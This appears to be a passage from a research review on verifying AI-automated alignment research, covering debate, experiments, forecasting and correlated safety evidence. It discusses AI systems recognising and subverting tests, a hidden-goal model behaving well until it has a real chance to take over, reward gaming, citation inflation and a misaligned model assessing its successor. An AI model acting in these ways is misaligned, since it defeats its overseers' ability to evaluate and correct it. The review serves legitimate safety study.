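To test whether debate helps people judge work they don't understand, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with help from the model and various forms of debate. Automated researchers could run many such experiments and suggest new forms of debate. Carlsmith also suggests simulating a simple civilisation, having models argue about how a policy would affect it, and then running the simulation to see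 which were right.

Other experiments would examine the models instead of their arguments, for instance by testing whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached an answer. These experiments would strengthen the process-focused checks described earlier.

Deciding that an AI system is ready for conceptual work is partly a conceptual judgement, so the plan may seem circular. Carlsmith replies that people wouldn't necessarily need to do a lot of physics to build an AI that can do physics. He accepts that someone would have to combine the evidence into an assessment of risk, but he is cautiously optimistic that this won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

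Even if he is right, someone has to decide whether a method that works on string theory and simulated civilisations will also work on arguments about alignment. Experts could examine that one question far more carefully than they could examine thousands of separate arguments. But if they got it wrong, every verdict that relied on the method would be in doubt.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on experiments to correct its mistakes. They agree that science has often recovered from bad judgement because later work exposed the errors, but this works less well in psychology than in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test. Physicists could also believe in the aether for decades without endangering anybody. But the decisive test of a claim that a powerful system is safe may be to deploy it, and if the claim is false, the harm could come before anyone can correct the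 mistake. Carlsmith similarly worries that developers, who can usually repeat a failed training run, may not get a second chance after a serious flaw in a safety assessment.

He agrees that nobody can safely give a superintelligent system a real opportunity to take over and watch what it does. He doesn't think this makes experiments inadequate, because people often make reliable predictions about situations they haven't tested. In his example, he can be confident, before handing Bob a butcher's knife, that Bob won't stab him. Critics therefore need to explain why a real opportunity to take over would change a system's behaviour.

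One possible explanation is that the system can tell a test from a real opportunity. People trust Bob partly because they don't suspect that he has behaved well all his life while waiting for a knife. A system with a hidden goal might do something similar, and its good record would then be very weak evidence. Carlsmith calls the subversion of tests a crucial problem but thinks further experiments can help, such as experiments on models in which researchers have deliberately produced this behaviour. He adds that researchers could also experiment on a superintelligent system itself if it had no immediate way to take over.

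Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than people, and somebody has to judge whether the results will hold for stronger ones. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how far people can extrapolate from safe tests. Researchers could gather evidence on this by predicting from smaller models how a larger one will behave, then checking the predictions while the larger model is still too weak to do serious harm. A record of accurate predictions would support Carlsmith, although it would never include the most dangerous case.

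### Slow tests and indirect measures

An experiment may take too long to be useful. Si and colleagues' participants spent about 4,400 hours carrying out 43 ideas, and a model can generate new ones much faster, so someone has to choose which to test. If they test only the ideas that look best on paper, they will learn which of those fail but not which rejected ideas would have worked. Testing a random sample of the rejected ideas as well would expose both kinds of mistake.

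AI agents can speed up testing only when each test is short. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each method needed a three-day test, five agents working in parallel would take 90 days to try 150 methods, compared with the two days they had. Alignment could then progress more slowly than model capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

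Rare failures take even longer to test for. By the rule used earlier, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure. At one task per machine per day, this would take 100 machines about ten months. A single failure during that time would show only that the problem exists, and the developers would have to fix it and restart the test.

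A quick test may also measure only a proxy. Chen and colleagues made two agents submit only methods that a model judged sufficiently novel, and the agents' benchmark scores matched or beat those from the ordinary runs. But in the Petri audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy, a difference the benchmarks did not show. The benchmarks and the audit are both proxies for how a model behaves after release, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether their gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

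The earlier debate about honesty shows how a proxy limits what researchers can conclude. Debater A claimed that a model trained on checkable questions would be honest in general, while debater B claimed that it would be honest only where someone could catch it lying. Researchers could give the model a task, let it believe that nobody kept the logs, and ask whether it had skipped any steps. If it lied more often than when it knew about the logs, that would be strong evidence against A's claim. If it stayed honest, B could reply that the model had guessed the logs existed. The researchers would then need separate evidence about what the model believed.

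### Which wrong ideas survive?

Experiments work well for showing that an idea fails when the idea predicts a visible effect soon. The prompting methods that impressed reviewers on paper and the training methods that worked on only one benchmark were ideas of this kind. Once someone has measured the result, a persuasive description does little to defend such an idea.

A wrong idea can survive any number of tests if the correct view predicts the same results. Suppose one view is that a model is safe, and a rival view is that it would misbehave only if it were certain that it had a real chance to take control. Both predict good behaviour in every test where the model isn't certain, so good behaviour in those tests isn't evidence against the rival view. A judge who gives that view a 10 per cent chance should still give it 10 per cent after 10,000 such tests. Its survival isn't a reason to believe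 it, since anyone can invent a danger that no test would reveal.

Sometimes a more specific version of the idea can be tested. Supporters of the rival view might claim that ordinary training produces such goals, and that these goals should show up in smaller models or in a model's internal activity. If the supporters can't name any prediction that differs from the other view's, the judge can only assess the argument. Carlsmith suspects that theories without empirical predictions are less useful for building safe systems. That is a fair reason to give such theories low priority, but it doesn't apply to the rival view here, which makes a definite prediction that nobody can safely test.

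Other conceptual work makes no prediction about behaviour. A definition of agency may turn out to be useless in practice, but no single result can show that it is false. A single result can't refute a choice of what to measure either, though finding that high scores lead to no benefit elsewhere is a good reason to choose a different measure.

As researchers test more claims, a growing share of the remaining errors will be in claims they cannot test. Suppose reviewers accept 100 claims, 70 of which are testable, and 30 per cent of each kind are wrong. If experiments catch nine in ten of the errors in the testable claims, only about 4 per cent of the surviving testable claims will be wrong, but the other 30 claims will still have an error rate of 30 per cent. Checking the reviewers' accuracy only on testable claims would not show whether their error rate on untestable claims was different,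 so a judge should record for each accepted claim whether anyone has tested it and what result would have led to its rejection.

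## Can the usefulness of an idea be forecast?

Researchers have to choose which ideas to test before they know which will work, and they can't test some ideas at all. In both cases, a person or a model can forecast how the idea will turn out. Whether anyone can check the forecast later depends on exactly what it predicts.

### What a forecast can be about

Suppose an agent proposes a training method that should make models admit when they have skipped part of a task. A forecaster could predict the result of a planned experiment, such as whether the method will at least halve the number of skipped steps that a model conceals in 500 tasks. The forecaster could also predict a later, more careful verdict, such as what three specialists will conclude after studying the argument for a week, or predict uptake, such as whether ten other research groups will use the method within two years. But people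 ultimately want to know whether the method will make future AI systems safer.

People can score forecasts of results, verdicts and uptake because each can be checked against a specific observation on a specific date. Forecasts about safety have no comparable check. If developers use a method and no disaster follows, the system might have been safe without it. Measuring the method's contribution would require comparing the real world with one in which nobody had thought of it. The most serious failures would also come too late for a score to be useful.

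Anyone who scores forecasts of usefulness must therefore score them against a proxy, such as experimental results, reviewers' judgments or adoption. A method can pass its planned experiment but make no difference to a more capable model, careful reviewers can make the same mistake, and many groups can adopt a bad method.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually give a probability, and the Brier score measures how far it was from what happened:

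score = (*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many events. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has an 80 per cent chance, answering 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 1 or hedging to 0.6 would raise it to 0.20, which is worse.

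The score needs a baseline, because it is easy to score fairly well on rare events. If 22 per cent of the events happen, a forecaster who knows only that rate and answers 0.22 every time scores about 0.17.

### Why rejected ideas need testing too

Suppose a forecaster picks the 100 most promising of 1,000 ideas, and a team tests only those and finds that 40 work. The team knows that the forecaster accepted 60 bad ideas, but not how many good ones it rejected. The team can't calculate the false acceptance rate either, because that is the share of all bad ideas that the forecaster accepted, and most bad ideas are probably among the 900 that nobody tested.

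Testing 90 of the rejected ideas, chosen at random, would roughly answer both questions. If 9 of them work, then about 90 of the 900 rejected ideas would have worked, more than twice as many as the team found among its favourites. With a sample this small, the true number could be from about 50 to 160. The other 810 or so were bad, so the false acceptance rate is 60 of the 870 bad ideas, or about 7 per cent. If researchers tested only the rejected ideas that still appealed to them, they would learn little about the rest.

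Much of the evidence on forecasting research comes from published papers, so it says little about ideas that nobody pursued.

### Which of two ideas will work better?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas that were compared in the same conference paper, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks, using descriptions with the results removed. The model could search papers from before June 2024, when its training data ended. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea appeared after that date, so the model could not have memorised the comparison.

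The system chose correctly in 77 per cent of pairs, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-4.1 with the same search tool but no fine-tuning. An answer counted only if the model chose the same idea when the order of the two was reversed.

Human experts also found the task hard. On 45 pairs about language models, the system got 29 right and a majority vote of five experts got 22. Using only the answers of the expert who turned out to be best on each topic would have given 27. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and a lead of seven pairs is small. The system was also right on 21 of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues' project, but that result could be due to luck.

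A forecaster might be responding to an idea's superficial features. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous AI laboratories to the losing ideas, and the system still did well. They also had a model suggest other features that might sway the system, and tested 289 of them. The system's accuracy averaged 81 per cent on pairs where the winning idea had more of the feature, and 69 per cent on pairs where it didn't. The system favoured complex and specialised ideas, and an author model could learn to exploit that preference.

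Newer models can do something similar without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to solutions for eight small machine-learning tasks, ran the changes, and asked five models to predict each new score. The tasks were old public competitions, but no model could have seen the results in training because the runs were new.

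Claude Opus 5.5 was the best forecaster, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82 per cent of the 269 changes in the analysis. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (*R*² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, testing only the idea that a forecaster ranks highest yields a fraction √*R*² of the gain from the best idea, or about 70 per cent for Opus 5.5. The weakest forecaster, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69 per cent of the time, and its top choice would yield about 36 per cent of the best gain. Models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were about those ideas.

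These figures probably overstate how well a judge would forecast the usefulness of research proposals. The models saw the code for each change, and the three strongest did worse without it. Each run also took at most 15 minutes, whereas a proposed research direction may take years. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so noise in the results may account for some apparent forecasting errors.

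A forecaster can also be right without having good reasons. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model on results from public leaderboards. It chose the better idea in 77 per cent of test pairs, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-5, though the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas. They then rewarded versions of the model for correct answers and for presenting reasons in a set format. One version stopped giving reasons but still received the format reward. Another sometimes preferred an idea because it was "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates. A person would therefore learn very little about whether to trust such a forecast by reading its reasons.

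### Will a training run make a model less safe?

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for predicting the effects of fine-tuning a model on flawed examples. Training on a narrow fault, such as flattering business advice, can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, and reading the examples often doesn't show whether this will happen. The forecaster has to predict, before training, whether a given dataset will noticeably increase a given failure in a given model.

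To get the answers, Chen and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions before and after training them. In one question, a user who plans to put all their savings into high-risk investments asks whether this is a smart move, and the sycophantic answer congratulates them. The full benchmark has more than 5,000 forecasting questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. The main test used 426 of these, about the five strongest models and about datasets that were not used to train the forecasters. The outcomes came from the team's own training runs, so the forecasters could not have read about them.

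Leading models did poorly when the team simply asked them for a forecast. On a set where the failure increased in half the cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 per cent.

The team did better by splitting the problem into four measurements. A model reads the dataset and rates how consistently the data encourages a given failure and how strongly it encourages misbehaviour of any kind. The other two are how often that failure increased in earlier training runs and how often the target model already shows it. A simple statistical formula, fitted to earlier results, turns the four numbers into a probability.

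In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't.

| Forecaster | Ranking score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Inkling, an open model, without training | 0.55 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on earlier outcomes | 0.68 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four measurements | 0.79 | 0.206 |
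| Formula using the four measurements | 0.80 | 0.134 |

The failure increased in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so anyone who knew this rate could have scored 0.17 by answering 0.22 every time. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well as the formula did, but its probabilities were so far off that it scored worse than this baseline.

The labels are also only a proxy for misbehaviour in use. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspect training examples, the models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but in the Petri audit, which tests open conversations, the advantage was too small to distinguish from noise. Each dataset had about 1,000 examples, and the study covered only one kind of training.

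### Predicting a later verdict

Many proposals are never tested in an experiment, so forecasters may have to predict what careful reviewers will think of them. In *AlphaIdeaBench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.7 Flash rate the novelty of 600 recent conference papers from 1 to 5, based on their titles and abstracts. They compared these ratings with scores based on reviewers' comments. The model's ratings for the novelty of the problem and of the method were within one point of those scores on 94 to 97 per cent of papers and identical on 43 to 58 per cent.

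The first pair of figures is weaker evidence of forecasting ability than it seems. The average score from the comments was close to 3, and a judge who gave every paper a 3 would be within one point whenever the comments implied a score from 2 to 4. The same model made the predictions and turned the comments into scores, so its biases may have affected both. Some of the reviews may also have been in its training data, which would make this a poor test of forecasting.

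*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) compares models' verdicts with the scores reviewers gave to 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR 2022 and 2023. It includes only papers on which the reviewers' scores were close. The models gave reasons similar to the reviewers' but often reached different verdicts. The poor result is more striking because the models may have seen these reviews in training, which could have helped them. It also suggests that expert-sounding reasons are not enough to justify trusting a model's verdict.

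Both benchmarks measure novelty, and an unsound idea can be very novel. For conceptual research, predicting what an expert will conclude about soundness after much longer study would be more useful. Experts would have to study only a random sample of the arguments, as in the earlier remedy for peer prediction. Spending 20 hours on each of 20 arguments out of 200 would take 400 hours instead of 4,000.

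A replication market is another way to gather forecasts. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a new team repeats a study and finds the same effect. A price of $0.70 means traders collectively put the chance at roughly 70 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 per cent can sell at that price and expect to gain 20 cents, so traders have an incentive to correct prices they believe are wrong. Psychologists and economists have run such markets on published experiments. For AI research, organisers could repeat a random sample of studies and refund the trades on the others.

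But a successful replication shows only that the result recurs. For example, the agent that named its test file "scheming_test.py" revealed to the model what the test was for. Anyone who reran its code would get the same misleading result, and the market would pay traders who had bet on a successful replication.

### Predicting citations

Citations are easy to count, so researchers can use them to build large training sets. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited far more than the other. They trained a model to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. On 904 pairs from 2025, later than any in its training data, the model was right 83.1 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent before training.

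The same model also predicted which of two papers had higher review scores (88.5 per cent accuracy) and which attracted more attention online (86.3 per cent). Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned something general about scientific value. It may instead have learned what makes a paper popular, since reviewers, researchers and the public may all respond to a timely topic or a confident abstract.

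Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train other models to propose ideas. Three language models preferred the larger trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version in 81.5 per cent of comparisons. Nobody carried out the ideas, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. In the execution study, the AI ideas lost their lead in the ratings once people carried them out.

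Journal prestige is a similar signal. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes models trained to predict journal tiers from short research pitches in eight fields. A good journal may check work more thoroughly than a paper's readers do, but its editors also favour some topics over others.

Another way to measure uptake is to see what researchers go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by six models with papers published in 2026. The models often found the directions researchers were moving in, but they were much worse at proposing the specific approaches researchers chose. The two models that had finished training before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than the newer models did, so the newer models apparently gained nothing from any of the papers they had already seen. A good proposal on an important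 question that everyone ignored would still count as a miss.

### Fashion and self-fulfilling forecasts

A model rewarded for predicted citations will tend to propose work in crowded fields, where more people can cite it. Correctness affects citations less than field size does, since a mistaken paper can collect citations from everyone who corrects it. In a small field such as alignment, an agent could also raise its citation count by writing more papers that cite its earlier ones.

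Forecasts can cause the outcomes they predict. Suppose 20 proposals are equally good, and a funder supports the 10 that a forecaster expects to catch on. Other groups take up 6 of the funded proposals and only 1 of the rest, because the funded teams had time and computers. The forecaster was right about 15 of the 20, although its choices were no better than random. A funder could detect this by choosing some projects by lottery and scoring the forecasts on those alone, provided that nobody who might take up the work sees the forecasts first.

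Acting on a forecast can also prevent anyone from finding out that it was wrong. If developers discard every dataset that a forecaster calls dangerous, they never learn which ones were harmless. To find out, they could train small, isolated models on a random sample of the discarded data, as long as the predicted failure is safe to observe.

### Does the skill carry over?

Some researchers hope that training a model to predict results that can be checked will improve its judgement on questions where nobody can check the answer. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Developers can't easily reward good designs because they can't tell which ones succeed, but they can train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. To do that well, it might have to learn what makes models lie, which could help it design a better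 test.

The objection is that nobody can measure whether the skill carried over. If developers could score the model's experiment designs, they could train it on those scores directly. The model may also have learned only how other models behave in the existing tests, in which case, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, the training is no better than the tests. If those other models behave well because they recognise the tests, a model could forecast the results perfectly and still be unable to predict whether they are honest elsewhere.

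Optimists sometimes reply that models trained mostly on checkable tasks have already become good at writing, which has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues think writing is a poor comparison for the harder case of work that people misjudge, because people can recognise good writing and reward it directly.

Researchers can measure how well a skill carries over between tasks that both have answers. Before training, the larger version of Tong and colleagues' citation model was right on 64.4 per cent of physics pairs. It reached 70.9 per cent after training only on computer science and 81.2 per cent after training on all fields, so training on computer science alone gave about two-fifths of the improvement. Mule and colleagues trained their models on language processing and tested them on 705 pairs from other fields, based on papers from 2024 or later. The best version was right on 49 per cent,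 compared with 25 per cent for random guessing under their rules. GPT-5 was right on 46 per cent, down from 61 per cent on language processing, so the pairs from other fields may have been harder.

Both experiments tested the model on the same kind of question in a new field. Moving from predicted scores to arguments about hidden goals is a much larger step. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either develop a theory that predicts when skills carry over, or find better ways of judging the real task and use those to check the training. It would also be useful to train a forecaster only on experimental results, then test it on the rated philosophical critiques that experts agree are bad. If the training didn't lower its false acceptance rate on those critiques, there would be reason to doubt the whole proposal.

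### How much wrong work would a forecaster accept?

Most of these accuracy figures don't show whether a model can forecast an idea's usefulness, because they only measure how often it picks the better of two ideas. The model has to pick one even when both are bad, so it could be right every time and still recommend only ideas that fail.

The formula in *Alignment Forecasting* gives a separate forecast for each case. On the balanced test it was right 69.7 per cent of the time, so its false acceptance and false rejection rates average about 30 per cent. Suppose both are 30 per cent, and developers plan 100 training runs, of which 22 would noticeably increase the failure they are checking for. Developers who followed the formula would approve about 7 of those 22 and about 55 of the other 78. About 11 per cent of the approved runs would then increase the failure, compared with 22 per cent if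 the developers approved everything. The formula would therefore be useful for filtering runs before a proper audit, but it would be a poor substitute for the audit.

There is little evidence on alignment. *Alignment Forecasting* covers one kind of training and relies on multiple-choice answers. Wen and colleagues' comparison with experts included at most 12 pairs on alignment, one of its five topics. Neither study tested forecasts of whether a new threat model was correct or whether a research direction would make AI safer, so neither provides a false acceptance rate for conceptual research. For now, forecasts are better suited to deciding which ideas people should examine first than to deciding which ideas to accept. The ideas examined first should include some low-ranked ones chosen at random.

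## How should verdicts that share errors be combined?

A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs an overall safety assessment, which draws on many pieces of research to estimate how likely the model is to be safe. For Bowkis and colleagues, this can be a formal safety argument, a risk report or one person's considered judgement. In the research programme they describe, each generation of agents helps to assess the next, so an overconfident assessment could result in a misaligned model helping to assess its successor.

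An assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is right within its stated uncertainty. This happens when whoever combines the papers treats an error they might all share as if it were independent in each paper.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a model is safe, then reads ten papers that each report a favourable result. Each result is twice as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, so each paper doubles the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become

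2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1,

and the chance that the model is unsafe is 1 / 1,025, or about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the persona selection model, the theory that training selects one of the characters a model has learned to imitate. Say the assumption is 80 per cent likely to hold, whether or not the model is safe. If it fails, an unsafe model would produce the same favourable results as a safe one. Let *L* be the chance that a safe model produces all ten results.

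- If the assumption holds, an unsafe model produces them with a chance of *L* / 1,024.
- If the assumption fails, an unsafe model produces them with a chance of *L*.
- Overall, an unsafe model produces them with a chance of 0.8 × *L* / 1,024 + 0.2 × *L*, or about 0.201*L*.
- From even starting odds, the chance that the model is unsafe is 0.201*L* / (*L* + 0.201*L*), or about 17 per cent.

The odds of safety are now about 5 to 1. Two fully independent papers would have given 4 to 1, so the other eight add very little. Even a thousand papers that shared this assumption would leave the chance of danger at just under 17 per cent.

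Ten favourable results out of ten are also evidence about the assumption. They are more likely if the papers would have come out that way regardless, so the judge should lower the chance that the assumption holds from 80 to 67 per cent. Averaging the two cases with the original weights (80 per cent of 0.1 plus 20 per cent of 50) gives 10 per cent, which is too low because it leaves out this update.

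Unanimous evidence can even reduce confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with police line-ups. It supposes that 1 per cent of line-ups are biased, and that witnesses at these pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. In a fair line-up, witnesses pick a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. After the first few, each further identification makes guilt less likely, because a long unanimous run is more typical of a biased line-up than of a fair one.

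The ten-paper example also shows where more research would help. An eleventh paper with the same assumption would lower the 17 per cent by less than a tenth of a point. A paper that doubled the odds without relying on the assumption would lower it to 9 per cent, and research that made the assumption 98 per cent likely would lower it to 2 per cent.

### Where the shared errors come from

Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of correlated uncertainty. Agents may share weights, training data and training methods, and agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers also share biases. The research process also produces shared errors, because different teams use the same methods, concepts and assumptions.

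Researchers have measured the overlap best for models acting as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges choose the better of two answers in 1,133 pairs with trusted labels. The judges were five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt. The average correlation *ρ* between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

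effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For *n* = 10, this gives an effective number of about 3.5. Adding more judges can't raise the effective number above 1/*ρ*, which is just under 5 here. The effective number describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so it doesn't mean that 3.5 independent judges would reach the same verdicts.

Stronger models' errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

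When models share errors, a majority vote can miss answers that some of them got right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, worse than the best single model (90.5 per cent). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

Comparing judges or papers in pairs, as in the earlier example of two reviewers with shared misses, may not reveal a dependency. Suppose three tests each miss a flaw half the time, and the third misses it exactly when the other two both catch it or both miss it. Any two of the tests look independent, but all three miss the flaw a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if all three were independent. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues note that if a new model learned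 to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

### Why debate doesn't yet handle this

The earlier objection to debate was that it suits deductive steps better than uncertain evidence. Shared errors are another problem for debate, and for any other method that judges the parts of a question separately.

Suppose a judge holds a separate debate on each of the ten papers and correctly concludes each time that the paper doubles the odds. Multiplying the ten verdicts still gives 0.1 per cent, because none of the debates was about the assumption the papers share. A debater could raise that assumption in an eleventh debate, on the assessment as a whole. The judge would then have to estimate how likely the assumption is and work out how it affects all the other verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues think no existing method does this satisfactorily.

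Practical experience is also limited. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using such oversight methods in production.

### Mapping the dependencies

A Bayesian network is a diagram of how uncertain facts affect one another. Each fact is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. The ten-paper example is a small network in which two nodes, "the model is safe" and "the assumption holds", each have an arrow to every result. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing the method from safety engineering, where people write structured arguments that a system is safe.

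In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built such a network for a claim that a safety system fails less than once in a thousand uses. The evidence was thousands of tests without a failure and a proof that the software meets its specification. The tests are convincing only if whatever checks their results can recognise a failure, and the proof only if the specification is right. A mistake in the specification could undermine both the tests and the proof.

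With one set of plausible numbers, each line of evidence alone left 12 per cent doubt, and the two together left 4.5 per cent. Multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4 per cent. In other settings, the benefit of combining them shrank as the two assumptions became more correlated, and at very high correlations, adding a successful proof to the testing slightly increased the doubt. Littlewood and Wright also searched for numbers that would produce strange results, and found a case where 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence from 99.6 to 66.8 per cent because they made faulty marking more likely. They take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would ever produce this.

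A full network needs many probabilities that nobody has measured. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer simpler rules. Suppose one piece of evidence gives 95 per cent confidence in a claim and another gives 90 per cent. If they are independent, multiplying the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent leaves a doubt of 0.5 per cent, so confidence rises to 99.5 per cent. If the stronger piece already rules out everything the weaker one does, confidence stays at 95 per cent. When nobody knows how the evidence overlaps, they recommend calculating confidence both ways. For the ten papers, the chance that the model is unsafe would depend almost entirely on the overlap, ranging from 0.1 per cent if they are independent to 33 per cent if they amount to a single paper.

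Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply the result by the assessor's confidence that the evidence is independent. If that confidence is 90 per cent, a result of 99.5 per cent falls to 89.5 per cent, which is less than the stronger piece of evidence gave alone. The rule is very cautious because it gives no credit if independence fails. Counting only the stronger piece in that case would give about 99 per cent overall.

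None of this shows that the methods give accurate answers. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a review for NASA, examined twelve techniques, five of them based on Bayesian networks. Most proposers had offered only a worked example with a plausible answer, and Graydon and Holloway found cases where most of the techniques gave implausible answers. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their newer rules avoid these counterexamples, but they still treat the numbers as a supplement to examining the argument itself.

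The larger problem is that a network includes only the dependencies its builders thought of, and they had to guess the probabilities. In the ten-paper example, lowering the assumption's probability from 95 to 60 per cent raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 5 to 29 per cent. A network does let other people see and dispute that guess. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing how well agents forecast sets of correlated events with known outcomes, which would show whether agents can at least combine correlated evidence.

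### Evidence that fails for different reasons

Another remedy is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the same assumptions. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which Bowkis and colleagues cite on Bayesian networks, suggests asking whether each piece of evidence can distinguish a claim from its negation. For safety research, that means asking how an unsafe model could have produced the same result. If the same answer, such as "it knew it was being tested", applies to every paper, the papers should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

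This kind of variety helped in a recent case. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations failed to detect severe misalignment in one version of a model, but that version showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. One case can't show how often a different test will reveal what a standard set has missed.

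Judges that err independently are hard to find. Littlewood and Wright note that studies of systems built in different ways to avoid shared failures have found independence "extremely elusive". Using a different kind of automated judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

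Hossain and colleagues found no clear benefit from choosing strong models from different developers. Errors correlated about as much between developers (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). The errors of strong models and small open models correlated at only 0.07. Adding five small models to six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, but GPT, Claude and Grok on their own had reached 93.3 per cent. On a second dataset, the mixed group was the most accurate. Adding independent judges therefore helps only if they are accurate enough, and checking that requires examples with trusted answers.

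Even in theory, varied evidence can confirm a claim less than uniform evidence does. *Failures of the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* describes Bayesian models in which this happens, including some where the sources are probably reliable. The paper still suggests that seeking varied evidence can be a useful rule in practice.

### Condensing a body of research

If an assessment rests on a few studies instead of thousands, people can examine each one and the dependencies are simpler. An agent could pick out the most important papers, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of importance. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent instead produce a small number of new studies designed to capture the findings of the whole body of work. A separate agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The new studies would score higher when the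 predictions were more accurate, and developers could train agents to raise this score.

Nobody appears to have tested this. The score could reward faithfulness to the original papers even when they are wrong. If ten papers share a false assumption, an agent would predict their conclusions very well from a condensed study that repeats it. The agent might also share the assumption and supply it even if the study left it out.

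Condensing could still help if people are more likely to notice an assumption in three studies than in a thousand. Researchers could test this by having agents write a large set of papers that all rely on one planted false assumption. One group of reviewers would get the full set and another would get the condensed version. Both would have the same amount of time, and the researchers would count how many reviewers in each group found the false assumption.

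### Keeping people who disagree

Science arguably corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, even though individual scientists often judge badly. If copies of one model or a few similar models did most of the research, a mistake could spread through the whole field with no independent group to catch it. One response is that people will continue to evaluate the important results for some time, and can give the agents new instructions when they notice a shared error. This works only for errors that people notice, and training for approval tends to leave unnoticed errors in place.

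People also share biases. Physicists working in separate laboratories and countries shared a mistaken belief in the aether. Adding reviewers who trained together and accept the same theories may help little more than adding copies of a model.

Some evidence suggests that a research community's structure affects whether its claims replicate. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of large automated experiments. Claims from more centralized communities were less likely to replicate. The study is observational, so something else about those communities may explain the difference. It also covers only claims that an experiment could check, and no comparable study exists for conceptual research.

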